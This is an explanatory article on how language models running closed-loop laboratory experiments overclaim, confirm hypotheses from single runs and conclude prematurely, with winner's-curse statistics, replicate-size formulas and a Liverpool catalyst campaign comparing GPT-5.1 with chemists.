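# Reliability of laboratory experiments run in a loop by language models: overclaiming, single-run confirmation and premature conclusions

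## How a language model runs laboratory experiments in a loop

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, robots carry them out, and the measurements go back to the software, which chooses the next experiments. Researchers call this cycle a closed loop. In many of these laboratories the software is a statistical optimiser. More recently, researchers have used large language models instead. These text-generating systems, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, can also search the literature, run analysis code, state a hypothesis in words and write a report.

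A language model returns a recipe and a number, as a numerical optimiser does, but it also writes an interpretation of the number, which can be wrong even when the number is right. For example, the model can describe a chance result as confirmation of a hypothesis, or drop a line of enquiry that the data have not settled.

Laboratories differ widely in how much freedom they give the model. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes an agent that picks which samples to measure on a chemistry instrument and interprets the readings, within limits set by humans. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports on a yeast laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, where language models work with a robot called Eve to pose questions, recommend experiments and evaluate the outcomes. According to Scientific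 American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, an OpenAI agent connected to the robots of the company Ginkgo Bioworks ran more than 36,000 reactions and brought the cost of making a protein 40 per cent below a published benchmark. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that such loops are harder than machine-run mathematics because checking a candidate mathematical solution takes almost no resources, while a laboratory test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

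### One turn of the loop

Researchers at the University of Liverpool built Opsight, a web platform that runs and logs such loops. In *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues used Opsight with GPT-5.1 to search for the mixture that makes the most hydrogen from water under light. The search was a campaign, meaning one complete sequence of experiments with one goal and one budget. Each vial was a run, meaning one experiment that gives one measurement.

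The campaign starts with an "experiment card", a file that states the aim, the ingredients and the limits. The Liverpool card listed 13 liquids, in steps of 0.25 mL, and 12 powders, in steps of 0.2 mg. A vial could hold at most 5 mL of liquid, 10 mg of powder and ten ingredients. It had to contain something that absorbs light and could not contain both acid and base. The target was the amount of hydrogen, measured in micromoles. The researchers attached ten files of background material. To deal with noise, they also gave the model a standing instruction to look for duplicates among earlier runs and to divide each new batch among replicates (fresh runs of the same conditions, to measure variation), small changes to good recipes, exploration and, where necessary, anchors (fixed conditions repeated in every batch to reveal drift).

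The model then writes hypotheses, usually three to six at a time, and proposes vials to test them. It chooses all sixteen vials in a batch before it has results from any of them. A small linking program adds control samples, tops each vial up with water and passes the order to the laboratory. There, a mobile robot carries the vials between stations that weigh out powders, pump in liquids, flush out the air with nitrogen, seal the caps and shine artificial sunlight on the samples. A gas chromatograph, which separates gases and records each as a peak, measures the hydrogen.

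The model receives the recipes it ordered, the amounts the robot actually dispensed and the hydrogen figures. It gets the peak areas from the chromatograms but not the chromatograms themselves, and it gets no information about changes in the mixtures' appearance that the chemists could see in the vials. The model uses the figures it receives to write a summary, revise its hypotheses and propose the next sixteen vials.

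The model keeps no memory from one call to the next. *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* (Cissé, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains that Opsight provides continuity by storing each campaign's record separately. The record includes the model's own comments as well as the measurements, so a mistaken sentence in one summary can become an input to later batches.

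### What the log holds

An Opsight log opens with a research summary of what the model learned from its literature search. The hypotheses come next, each with a name, a short rationale, a confidence label of high, medium or low, and the recipes meant to test it. Periodic summaries then describe what the model has learned and what it will do next. When the budget runs out, Opsight writes a final report with an executive summary, an overview of the search, key insights and recommendations for future experiments.

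One entry from a simulated campaign, "NaOH + disilicate synergy", tests whether two bases together raise the pH and improve the chemistry at the catalyst's surface. It is labelled "medium" confidence and has four recipes with different amounts of each base. Another entry, which varies the amount of catalyst, is labelled "high" and has two recipes. The model generates these labels as text when it proposes a hypothesis, before the runs that test it, and the published format doesn't tie them to a probability or a number of replicates. A reader can easily mistake "high" in a log for a test result, when it only describes an expectation.

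The log of one 33-batch sequence in the Liverpool robot campaign contains 89 named hypotheses, 30 of them variations on a single leading recipe. Cissé and colleagues have published 624 logs from simulated campaigns, so readers can compare what the model wrote with the data it had at the time.

### Bayesian optimisation, and what a language model changes

Bayesian optimisation is a statistical method for finding the best settings of an expensive experiment in few runs. It fits a model, usually a Gaussian process, to the runs made so far. For every untried recipe, the model gives a predicted output and an uncertainty, which is small near measured recipes and large far from them. An acquisition function combines the prediction and uncertainty into a score for each recipe. A common choice is expected improvement, EI(x) = E[max(0, f(x) − y_best)], where f(x) is the true output of recipe x and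 y_best is the highest output so far. This is the average amount by which x would exceed y_best, counting any shortfall as zero. A recipe can score highly because its predicted output is high or because its output is very uncertain. The laboratory runs the recipe with the highest score, refits the model and repeats.

The method allows for noise. If each reading is y = f(x) + ε, where ε is a random error, the fitted model moves only part of the way towards one surprising reading, and replicates move it further. However, the method has no knowledge of chemistry. Cissé and colleagues recall an earlier robot campaign in which three dyes all harmed the reaction, but the algorithm tracked each dye separately and never inferred that dyes in general were harmful. The method also tends to start slowly, because its first recipes are often random, and it does not explain why a recipe works.

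A language model can take over the whole job, reading the results as text and proposing the next recipes itself. It can also serve as the predictive model inside Bayesian optimisation, an approach that *Bayesian Optimization of Catalysis with In-Context Learning* (Ramos, Michtavy and colleagues, 2026) applied to catalysts. *Language-Based Bayesian Optimization Research Assistant (BORA)* (Cissé, Evangelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) introduced a hybrid of the language model and Bayesian optimisation. BORA tracks the average uncertainty of the Gaussian process over a fixed set of points and compares it with the largest uncertainty seen so far. While scores keep improving, or once the average falls below 30 per cent of that maximum, plain Bayesian optimisation chooses the next run. If progress stalls with the average above 50 per cent, the language model proposes its own recipes. If progress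 stalls with the average between 30 and 50 per cent, the language model picks two of five candidates supplied by Bayesian optimisation. BORA also keeps a measure of trust in the language model, and when the model's suggestions score well, the software calls on it sooner at the next stall. This measure depends only on the scores, not on whether the model's stated reasons were correct.

Cissé and colleagues ran 20 campaigns of 150 runs with each method on a simulated hydrogen experiment with a maximum of 28.37 micromoles per hour. Bayesian optimisation alone reached an average of 11.6, compared with 25.3 for a hybrid with OpenAI's o3 model and 26.2 for o3 alone. They caution that other variants of Bayesian optimisation might do better. Gupta, Hartford and Liu found in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* that classical methods consistently did better on tasks in genetics and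 molecular design. The simulation by Cissé and colleagues was also free of noise, so a single run was enough to know what a recipe yields. The scores therefore measure how well a method searches, but not how well it copes with readings that vary.

### Four sources of variation

Measurement noise is variation between readings when the true conditions are the same. After their campaign, Yeow and colleagues measured one of the model's best recipes 15 more times. The results averaged 117 micromoles of hydrogen per hour with a standard deviation of 17, so a single vial could easily have given 100 or 134. Small differences in dispensing may account for part of this spread. An earlier recipe, measured five times, averaged 93 with a standard deviation of only 3, so a noise estimate from one recipe is not reliable for another.

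Execution noise is the difference between the conditions ordered and those carried out. In 99.6 per cent of 4,526 liquid dispenses, the Liverpool robot came within half a step of the amount ordered. It was less precise with powders, missing by 0.2 mg or more, at least one full step, in 40 of 143 dispenses. Yeow and colleagues note that a vial with such an error may be better treated as a different recipe. The model had the dispensed amounts and used them. But after the first batch it wrote that "the system appears low in measurement noise", and in the next sentence that the batch contained no true replicates. Without replicates it had no basis for calling the noise low, though it ordered some for the next batch.

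Drift is a change in materials or instruments over time that shifts one batch's readings relative to another's. The Liverpool team replaced its stock solutions at least every four days and made its organic catalysts in two lots. The lots were comparable in optical and particle-size checks, and the team reported no measured drift. Still, the switch between lots shows how drift could go unnoticed. The team started using the second lot when it cut the illumination time from 60 minutes to 15, so either change could have caused a difference in hydrogen readings before and after the switch.

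Agent variability comes from the model itself, which gives different answers to the same input on different occasions. Yeow and colleagues restarted the campaign 20 times from the same card and files and compared the first batches. In 14 of the restarts, the model included SDS, a soap-like surfactant, in at least one of its 16 recipes. The combination of ingredients that later led the first phase of the real campaign appeared in only one restart. At batch 24, with results from 23 batches available, the model proposed that combination in all 20 restarts. The accumulated data had narrowed the differences, but a laboratory that runs a campaign once sees only one of the paths the model might have taken.

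### A good recipe and a supported explanation

A campaign can produce a recipe that scores well and a claim about why it does. Both come from the same runs and often appear in the same sentence of a summary, but they need different evidence.

The evidence that a recipe works comes from repeating it, and doesn't require knowing why it works. The laboratory needs confirmation runs, which are replicates it makes after picking out a result and judges without counting the run that drew attention to it. If the claim is that one recipe beats another, both need replicates, preferably in the same batch so that drift affects them equally.

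Testing an explanation requires controls, which are runs that leave out the supposed cause and keep everything else the same. A simulated campaign in Cissé and colleagues had no such control. The first eight runs all contained a fixed dose of the dispersant SDS. In the ninth, the model replaced it with another dispersant, PVP, on the hypothesis that PVP would stabilise the catalyst. Both substances lowered the output in that system, but PVP lowered it less, so the output rose and the hypothesis appeared to be supported. A run with neither dispersant would have revealed the mistake, whereas repeating the ninth run would only have confirmed the higher output.

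A claim about mechanism needs still more evidence, usually a measurement of something other than the score. Later in the same campaign, the language model reduced the amount of catalyst, reasoning that less catalyst would scatter less light, and the results improved. The simulator was a statistical model, fitted to earlier laboratory data, that predicted a hydrogen figure from each recipe. It did not model light, so no run in it could have tested the explanation.

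The Liverpool chemists did make such tests by hand after noticing that SDS raised the output of their real catalyst. They tried two other surfactants with the same type of charge, five times each, and found the same benefit, which suggests that the effect comes from this class of surfactant and not from SDS alone. They also measured the particles. Most were around 43 nanometres across without SDS, but the median was 7.8 micrometres with it. Although the recipe was good, growth on that scale fits badly with one argument the model had given for trying SDS, that it would stabilise the particles through their charge.

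Finding a result is also separate from explaining it when other kinds of software run the experiments. Research POP's *National Taiwan University, UCLA and UNC teams make autonomous catalyst discovery more* (2026) describes a platform, built around a chemistry-informed decision model, that tested about 1,200 catalyst recipes over some 3,000 hours. The article treats finding a recipe that works and explaining why it works as separate problems.

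### Three ways to go wrong

Single-run confirmation means calling a hypothesis supported after one unreplicated run. It happens when the model reads a batch of results and writes its summary. If two recipes have the same true output and each varies with a standard deviation of 17, as in the Liverpool repeats, single vials of the two will differ by 24 or more about a third of the time, assuming normally distributed errors. A model that compares single vials will therefore often mistake random variation for a real effect.

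Premature conclusion means closing a question or ending a search before there is enough evidence to do so. It enters the loop when the model decides what to leave out of the next batch, and it can happen even without measurement noise. In one of the noise-free simulated campaigns, GPT-5 wrongly concluded that adding base harmed the reaction and planned its next recipes without any. Later batches included base again, but too late, and the campaign finished at 12.77 micromoles per hour, less than half of the possible 28.37, which required two bases together.

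Overclaiming means stating a result more strongly or more generally than the record supports. It can happen in any summary and does the most damage in the final report, which people may read without the log. Replication does not prevent it, because even a well-measured result can be generalized too far. For example, "surfactants suppress hydrogen production" would be a fair summary of the simulated system but false for the catalyst in the robot campaign. Overclaiming is not unique to language models. In 2023, the A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had autonomously made dozens of new materials. According to Scientific American, the paper later needed a correction, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

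## How chance produces a winning result

An agent that compares recipes on one run each will regularly find a winner even when no recipe is better than the others. A short calculation shows how often this happens and how large the false gain looks. It assumes a reaction with a true yield of 100, in any unit, and readings that vary around that value with a standard deviation of 15, which is close to the noise in the Liverpool team's repeats of one good catalyst recipe. It also assumes that the errors are independent and normally distributed.

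### The best of sixteen identical recipes

Suppose an agent runs sixteen recipes once each, and every recipe has a true yield of 100. The readings still vary, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15. The highest of sixteen draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best reading is about 100 + 1.77 × 15 = 126.5. A single run stays below 115 with probability 0.841, so the chance that at least one of the sixteen shows an apparent improvement of more than 15 per cent is 1 − 0.841^16, or 94 per cent.

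Picking the highest reading introduces bias, even though the individual readings are unbiased (repeats of any recipe would average 100). Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that an option chosen for its high estimate will, on average, turn out worse than that estimate, even when all the estimates are unbiased. The effect is better known as the winner's curse, a name that comes from auctions. When builders bid for a contract, the lowest bidder is often the one who most underestimated the cost.

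Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Write m for a measured value and t for a true one. Let w be the option with the highest measurement and b the option that is truly best. Then:

m_w − t_w ≥ m_w − t_b ≥ m_b − t_b

The left-hand step holds because no option has a higher true value than b, and the right-hand step holds because no option has a higher measurement than w. The last term averages zero because the measurements are unbiased, so the winner's overstatement, m_w − t_w, averages zero or more. This is true even if the errors aren't normal or the recipes differ.

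The overstatement grows with the number of options. Smith and Winkler put it at 0.56 standard deviations for the best of two identical options, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. In the yield example, the expected best reading is about 108 with two recipes, 123 with ten and 138 with a hundred. Smith and Winkler note that positively correlated errors reduce the effect. If a lamp runs bright for a whole batch, it raises all sixteen readings and does not change which is highest. A bright lamp can still change which vial has the highest reading when the agent compares vials from different batches.

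### Why a retest falls back

If the agent repeats the winning recipe, the expected reading is 100, a drop of 26.5. The drop doesn't mean the recipe has failed. The first reading contained a large lucky error, and the second contains a fresh error that is as likely to be low as high. All seventeen readings, including the retest, have the same chance of being the highest, so the retest beats the original only once in seventeen times. After an extreme result, the next reading tends to be closer to the average, which statisticians call regression to the mean. An agent that doesn't expect the drop may look for a cause, such as a stale solution or a leaking cap.

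Real recipes do differ, and then the retest falls only part of the way. If T is the standard deviation of the true yields across recipes and s is the standard deviation of the noise, and both are normal, then:

expected true yield = average + [T² / (T² + s²)] × (reading − average)

Suppose sixteen recipes have true values that average 100 with a standard deviation of T, and each recipe is measured once with noise of standard deviation s. If T and s are both 15, the readings have a standard deviation of 21.2 and the best of the sixteen is about 137.5. Half of its excess over 100 is real, so the winning recipe's true value is about 118.7. If T is 7.5 and s is still 15, the best reading is about 130, but only a fifth of the excess is real and the true value is about 106.

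Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction of this kind, which shrinks every estimate towards the value expected beforehand. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probabilities. In a new campaign the agent would have to estimate T and s from its own data, which requires replicates.

### What one comparison can show

To test a hypothesis, an agent compares a changed recipe with a control. With one run of each, both readings are noisy and their variances add, so the difference has a standard deviation of √(15² + 15²), or about 21.

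Suppose the changed recipe comes out 15 ahead. If the change does nothing, a lead at least that large occurs by chance 24 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the true effect runs from about −27 to +57, which includes both serious harm and a gain of more than half.

The run is very weak evidence for the hypothesis that the true gain is 15, because a lead of exactly 15 is only 1.28 times as probable under that hypothesis as it is if the true gain is zero. An agent that gave the hypothesis a 10 per cent chance before the run should raise it only to 12.5 per cent afterwards.

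Picking the best of several results makes the comparison less reliable. If the agent tries sixteen ineffective changes and compares the best reading with one control run, the best reading will beat the control by chance in sixteen cases out of seventeen.

### How many replicates a comparison needs

Averaging n runs divides the standard deviation of the result by √n. From this comes a formula for the number of replicates, which the medical guide *Statistical primer* sets out for comparing two averages:

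n = 2(z1 + z2)² s² / d²

Here n is the number of runs in each arm (the changed recipe and the control), s is the standard deviation of the noise, and d is the smallest true difference that the experiment should be able to detect. The value z1 sets the rate of false alarms and is 1.960 for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. The value z2 sets the power, which is the probability of detecting a true difference of size d, and is 0.842 for 80 per cent power. The factor of 2 is there because both arms are noisy.

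For a true gain of one standard deviation, d equals s and n = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² = 15.7, so the experiment needs about 16 runs per arm. Testing one hypothesis therefore takes 32 vials, or two full batches on the Liverpool robot. The formula assumes that s is known. When s has to be estimated from the same runs, the exact calculation gives a slightly larger n, and *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* recommends the exact calculation for groups smaller than about 30.

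The number of replicates needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. Halving the gain to 7.5 quadruples the number to about 63 per arm, while a gain of 30 needs only about four by the formula and slightly more by the exact calculation. A chemist looking for a doubling of the yield needs very few replicates.

The variation used in the formula has to match the claim. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied loops in which a language model improves the written instructions of a software agent. To compare two such methods, they add the variation between whole runs of a method to the variation between repeated scores of one finished product. In nine papers they surveyed, the median lead of a new method over its strongest rival was 3.4 percentage points. Detecting a lead of that size on Terminal-Bench, a set of computer tasks, would take about 23 runs per method.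 Similarly, showing that one laboratory agent searches better than another requires repeated campaigns, because repeated vials from a single campaign don't measure how much the agent varies between campaigns.

### How many confirmed hypotheses are true

Suppose an agent tests 1,000 changes to a recipe. A hundred of them raise the yield by 15, and the other 900 have no effect. The agent calls a change confirmed if the changed recipe beats the control in a single comparison. A change that works passes with probability 0.76, which gives 76 correct confirmations. A change with no effect passes half the time, which gives 450 wrong ones. Only 76 of the 526 confirmed changes work, or 14 per cent, which is barely more than the 10 per cent that work among all the changes tested.

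If an agent tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, at the 5 per cent significance level with 80 per cent power, it will on average confirm 80 true hypotheses and 45 false ones. Only 64 per cent of the confirmed hypotheses are then true. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, works through the same numbers for candidate drugs. The 45 false results include both apparent gains and apparent losses, so if the agent counted only gains, the share of confirmed hypotheses that are true would rise to 78 per cent.

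The single run confirms nearly as many true hypotheses as the full test, 76 against 80, but it also confirms ten times as many false ones. The odds that a confirmed hypothesis is true equal the odds before the test multiplied by the power and divided by the false-alarm rate. Winning a single run multiplies the odds by 1.5, and passing the full test multiplies them by 16.

The table compares the rules for a true gain of 15 when one hypothesis in ten is true. Colquhoun simulated the tests with 4, 8 and 16 runs per arm. The other figures come from the formulas above.

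| Rule for "confirmed" | True gains detected | False alarms | Average gain seen when a true gain passes | Confirmed hypotheses that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats the control once | 76% | 50% | 24 | 14% |
| 5% test, 4 runs per arm | 22% | 5% | 27 | 33% |
| 5% test, 8 runs per arm | 46% | 5% | 21 | 51% |
| 5% test, 16 runs per arm | 78% | 5% | 17 | 63% |

A proper test is also unreliable when it has too few replicates. With four runs per arm, it misses most real gains, and those it finds look almost twice their true size because they tend to pass only when chance has inflated them. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* describes it as a fallacy to assume that an effect must be strong if it shows up in such a small experiment, since noise can carry a weak effect over the significance threshold.

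The weakest assumption in the calculation is that one hypothesis in ten is true. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) reached the title's conclusion using a similar model with added terms for bias and competing teams. Goodman and Greenland (2007) replied in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis* that the model made strong evidence almost impossible, though they agreed that more claims are false than many people suspect. According to *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, other critics thought the model assumed that too few hypotheses are true.

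More than one in ten of the hypotheses proposed by a language model with a good knowledge of chemistry may well be true. If half were true, 60 per cent of those confirmed by a single win would be true, against 94 per cent of those confirmed by the full test. But the agent cannot learn what share of its hypotheses are true by counting its single-run confirmations. In the example, it would count 526 confirmations when only 100 of its hypotheses were true.

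Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) showed in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* that replication raises the share of positive findings that are true. If the agent gave each of the 125 hypotheses that passed the full test a second, independent test of the same quality on fresh data, about 97 per cent of those that passed again would be true. For hypotheses that won a single run, requiring a second single-run win would raise the share only from 14 to 20 per cent.

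Results just below the 0.05 significance threshold deserve particular caution. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no true effect. In Colquhoun's simulations, where one hypothesis in ten was true, 76 per cent of results with p-values between 0.045 and 0.05 were false positives. Colquhoun advises treating such a result as no more than "worth another look". All these figures assume one planned test per hypothesis, and checking repeatedly as runs come in produces more false positives.

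### How a loop builds on a false winner

In a single round of screening, a false winner may waste only a retest. In a closed loop, it also determines which experiments the agent runs next. Suppose the second batch consists of sixteen small variations on the false winner, all with a true yield of 100. The expected best of the 32 readings so far is 131, and after ten such batches it is about 140. A graph of the best result to date would rise steadily even though the true yield had not improved.

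The false record also makes real improvements harder to recognise. A recipe with a true yield of 115 will beat a recorded 126.5 in a single run only 22 per cent of the time. Bayesian optimisation has the same problem, because the expected-improvement score depends on the highest output so far. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) explains that noise makes the true value of that output unknown, and that one remedy is to use the fitted model's best average prediction instead of the best reading. *Improving Adaptive Seamless Designs through Bayesian optimization* (2021) also uses the model's average to choose the final design, and then calls for an independent evaluation, because the original reading is still likely to overstate the design's performance.

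The runs clustered around a false winner provide evidence against it. If small changes to the recipe hardly affect the true yield, the average of the sixteen variations will be close to 100, with a standard error of 15/√16 = 3.75, which puts it about seven standard errors below the record. Fitting a statistical model to all the readings would therefore lower the estimated yield. But an agent that looks for encouraging results will probably find one, since there is again a 94 per cent chance that some variation passes 115. The clustering wastes runs either way, but it reinforces the error only if the agent keeps focusing on the highest readings and ignores the average.

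Zeng and colleagues observed this in software. Their loops changed an agent's instructions, tried the new version once on each task and kept it if the total score rose. The researchers then re-scored every version from sixteen such loops, with eight attempts per task. The agents had improved by 6.9 to 9.0 percentage points according to the loops' own scores, but the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points on re-scoring. All the loops started from the same instructions, yet by the end the true quality of their agents varied with a standard deviation of roughly 2 to 5 points.

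In one pool of 100 candidate instructions, the best had a success rate of 57.5 per cent, compared with an average of 49.2 per cent. But in a separate test, where the true differences were small compared with the noise, selecting on a single attempt picked the better of two candidates 49.7 per cent of the time, no better than chance. In the yield example, the two recipes differ by one standard deviation, and a single run of each identifies the better one 76 per cent of the time. A laboratory looking for large effects should therefore do better than these software loops, though one refining an already good recipe may not.

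Repeating a measurement does not remove errors that recur every time. In *WingBench* (2026), AI agents search for better wing designs, and the designs are scored by a surrogate (a fitted model standing in for the full calculation). Repeated evaluations of the same wing agreed in 800 of 809 cases, so noise hardly affects the choice of winner. But the surrogate is least accurate far from the data used to build it, and the search pushes designs away from that data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate on average but the gain it predicts for the chosen option is entirely illusory. In a laboratory, an instrument that counted a by-product as the product would overrate recipes that yield a lot of the by-product. Every replicate would repeat the mistake, and only a different kind of measurement would expose it.

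### When a search can tolerate the error

A defender of single runs can reply that a search only needs to find a good recipe, even if the estimate of its yield is inaccurate. Similarly, a post on Columbia University's statistics blog, *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), says that picking the option that looks best can be a sound decision even though its estimated value is too high. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that a decision maker who wants to minimise regret, the loss from not choosing the best option, cares only about true outcomes and so only needs to pick the right option.

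The yield example supports this reply. If the true yields again have a standard deviation of 15, the best of the sixteen recipes has a true yield of 126.5 on average, and the recipe with the highest single reading has a true yield of 118.7. Picking that recipe therefore achieves 71 per cent of the available gain without any replicates. Using the same sixteen vials to run eight recipes twice each would achieve slightly less, about 117.4. The unreplicated batch is therefore the better use of the vials for choosing a recipe, although it would be badly wrong to report its winning reading of 137.5 as that recipe's yield.

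The case for single runs is stronger when the recipes' true yields are further apart. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives figures for three options, replacing earlier ones that understated the winner's curse because of a simulation error. With true yields of 85, 100 and 115, single runs pick the best recipe 73 per cent of the time, and the winning reading is too high by about 8 on average. With true yields of 55, 100 and 145, they pick the best recipe 98 per cent of the time, and the winning reading is too high by only about 1 on average. The case is stronger still when scoring has no noise. Zeng and colleagues note that loops that evolve computer programs and score them deterministically have shown steadily accumulating gains.

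A mistake must also be easy to correct. A false winner is tolerable if the search keeps exploring elsewhere and retests the final recipe before anyone relies on it, but not if the false winner takes up most of the remaining budget or commits a factory to an expensive ingredient that does nothing.

Explaining why a recipe won leaves much less room for error than choosing a recipe. If all sixteen recipes are equally good, the agent can choose any of them without harm, but it would be wrong to conclude that the winner's extra ingredient raises the yield. The agent may then use that false conclusion to rule out other recipes, and chemists may apply it to reactions that the campaign never tested.

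## A robot catalyst campaign and the repeat test of its best results

In their Liverpool campaign, Yeow and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 and a team of chemists the same starting data and let each choose ten more batches for the robot. They then made the best recipes 15 more times each to test how well the results held up. The chemists' recipe produced the most hydrogen on average, and the researchers titled their paper *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*. The repeats give good estimates of what the recipes yield but much weaker evidence about who searches better, because the chemists searched only once and the model little more than once.

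### A shared start and several finishes

The model chose the first 23 batches (368 vials) from the 25 ingredients on the experiment card. For batches 1 to 20, the robot lit each vial for 60 minutes. The researchers then saw in the chromatograms that some hydrogen peaks had split in two, a sign that the detector had reached its limit. Readings above about 60 micromoles per hour were therefore unreliable and possibly too low. The model couldn't have noticed this because it received only the peak areas, and replicates would not have revealed it either.

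The researchers cut the illumination from 60 minutes to 15, told the model why, and suggested that it use batches 21 to 23 to re-measure its strongest recipes. Dividing the old readings by four could have replaced these 48 vials only if hydrogen formed at a constant rate from the first minute and the old readings were accurate. Saturation may also have hidden differences between the best recipes. The leading recipe from the 60-minute runs contained 0.5 mL of platinum solution. In the 15-minute runs, the model got better results with 1.25 mL, and the chemists' final candidates contained 1.5 to 2 mL.

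After batch 23 the campaign split into branches:

- **The chemists' branch.** Four of the researchers chose ten batches. They logged 34.65 person-hours of reading data, discussing hypotheses and picking recipes, or about 13 minutes per vial.
- **The main model branch.** GPT-5.1 chose ten batches, with instructions to maximise hydrogen and look for substantial improvements instead of fine-tuning the current best. The researchers ran the last four of these batches twice, the second time with a new prompt, so this branch has two endings.
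- **The monitored model branch.** GPT-5.1 started again from batch 23 with reworded instructions. The researchers watched its progress and restarted it at four of the ten batches, when its data analysis failed.

With both endings of the main branch, the whole study came to 912 vials.

### How each side used its repeats

The researchers expected noisy results because the catalysts are fine particles suspended in liquid, and such mixtures can behave differently from vial to vial. In their noise-handling prompt, they therefore told the model to run replicates, judge measurement noise and execution noise separately, and prefer recipes that held up on repetition over single high readings. In effect, they were warning it about the winner's curse. Yeow and colleagues acknowledge that every replicate uses a vial that could have tested something new.

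The model repeated recipes more often than the chemists did. The chemists tested 88 different recipes in 160 vials, so 72 vials were repeats. With 160 vials in each branch, the model tested 75 different recipes in the main branch, counting its second ending, and 64 in the monitored branch, leaving 85 and 96 repeats.

The chemists concentrated their repeats at the beginning and end of the campaign. In the first six batches they ran 24 recipes three times each and another 24 once, to screen six inorganic powders at four doses each. They mostly tried new recipes in batches 7 and 8. They then used six vials of batch 9 and all sixteen of batch 10 to retest three leading recipes, which differed only in the amount of platinum solution. These 22 confirmation runs took 14 per cent of the budget.

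Even so, the chemists' comparisons could reliably detect only fairly large differences. If readings vary with a standard deviation of 8 micromoles per hour, as they later did for the chemists' winner, two recipes with three runs each must differ by at least 18 for the comparison to detect the difference 80 per cent of the time. With a standard deviation of 17, they must differ by at least 39. The last batch, with five or six vials per recipe, could not reliably separate finalists that differed by less than about 14. This matters little if the aim is only to choose a good recipe.

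Yeow and colleagues sorted the repeats into three classes according to the evidence available before each one:

| Class | Earlier evidence on the recipe |
|---|---|
| Reliability-driven | The result had failed, was missing or invalid, or looked unstable because replicates disagreed or because noise or uncertainty was in the top fifth |
| Exploitation-driven | The result was stable, and the recipe was in the top five or the top fifth for hydrogen |
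| Potentially unnecessary | The result was stable, and the recipe was a middling or poor performer |

This is a reasonable way to look for waste, but the labels don't measure how useful a repeat was. Some recipes will always fall in the noisiest fifth, even if every recipe in the campaign is steady. A confirmation run of a leading recipe counts as exploitation if the earlier readings agreed, although such runs correct the winner's curse. An anchor made from a steady, middling recipe would count as potentially unnecessary, although it could be a good way to detect drift. The labels also don't reflect why a repeat was run. Batch 13, for example, copied batch 12 exactly because the model's data-analysis tool had failed.

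The model used the noise-handling prompt throughout, so we can't tell from the study how many replicates it would have ordered without it. Across the three branches, those with more distinct recipes had better final results, but with so few branches the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. The match is therefore only weak evidence that the model lost because it repeated too much.

### Fifteen more vials of each winner

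The branches had repeated their best recipes different numbers of times, so the researchers measured each recipe 15 more times. The chemists' recipe averaged 126 micromoles of hydrogen per hour, with a standard deviation of 8. The best recipe from the main model branch averaged 117, with a standard deviation of 17, and the best from the monitored branch averaged 103, with a standard deviation of 15. All 45 confirmation runs came after the recipes were chosen, so the winner's curse does not inflate these averages.

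To judge a gap between two averages, one compares it with its standard error, the typical size of the error in the gap due to noise. For two recipes with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and 15 runs each, this is:

standard error = √(s₁²/15 + s₂²/15)

For the chemists' recipe and the main model recipe, the result is √(64/15 + 289/15), or 4.9. The table gives all three comparisons, with 95 per cent confidence intervals that allow for the unequal variation.

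| Comparison | Gap | Standard error | Gap in standard errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemists over main model branch | 9 | 4.9 | 1.9 | −1 to 19 |
| Chemists over monitored model branch | 23 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 14 to 32 |
| Main over monitored model branch | 14 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 2 to 26 |

The chemists' recipe is clearly better than the one from the monitored branch and probably better than the main model recipe. If the chemists' recipe and the main model recipe were equally good, a gap of 9 or more in either direction would occur about 8 per cent of the time. Detecting a true gap of 9 with 80 per cent power would take about 35 vials of each. If the retest figures are the true ones, a comparison using one vial of each would have put the main model recipe ahead about a third of the time.

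The chemists' recipe also gave steadier readings, with less than a quarter of the variance of the main model recipe's. If the errors are normally distributed, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. A laboratory that needs the same output every day might prefer the chemists' recipe for this reason alone.

These figures treat the 15 readings of each recipe as independent. The 45 vials would fill nearly three of the robot's 16-vial batches. If each recipe were run in its own batch, a fault in one batch would look like a difference between recipes.

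The retest also gives a rough idea of how much each branch improved on what it inherited. The best recipe from the 60-minute phase averaged 93 in its own repeats. The chemists' winner was 33 higher, the main model winner 24 higher and the monitored winner 10 higher, so the main branch made nearly three-quarters of the chemists' gain. The true starting point may have been somewhat higher than 93, because by batch 24 the model already favoured a version with more platinum.

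When the researchers replaced SDS in the 93-micromole recipe with ammonium lauryl sulfate, one of two related surfactants they tried by hand, the average rose to 108 micromoles. This gain was about as large as the gain from the monitored branch's ten batches. No branch could have made this substitution because the surfactant was not on the card.

### One human search against two model searches

The paper's title can be read as a claim that the model could not do without chemists in this particular experiment, and the record supports that reading. The researchers spotted the saturated detector, changed the illumination time, rewrote the instructions and restarted the model when its analysis failed. The model needed this help partly because of what it was given to work with. A model with access to the chromatograms might have detected the split peaks itself.

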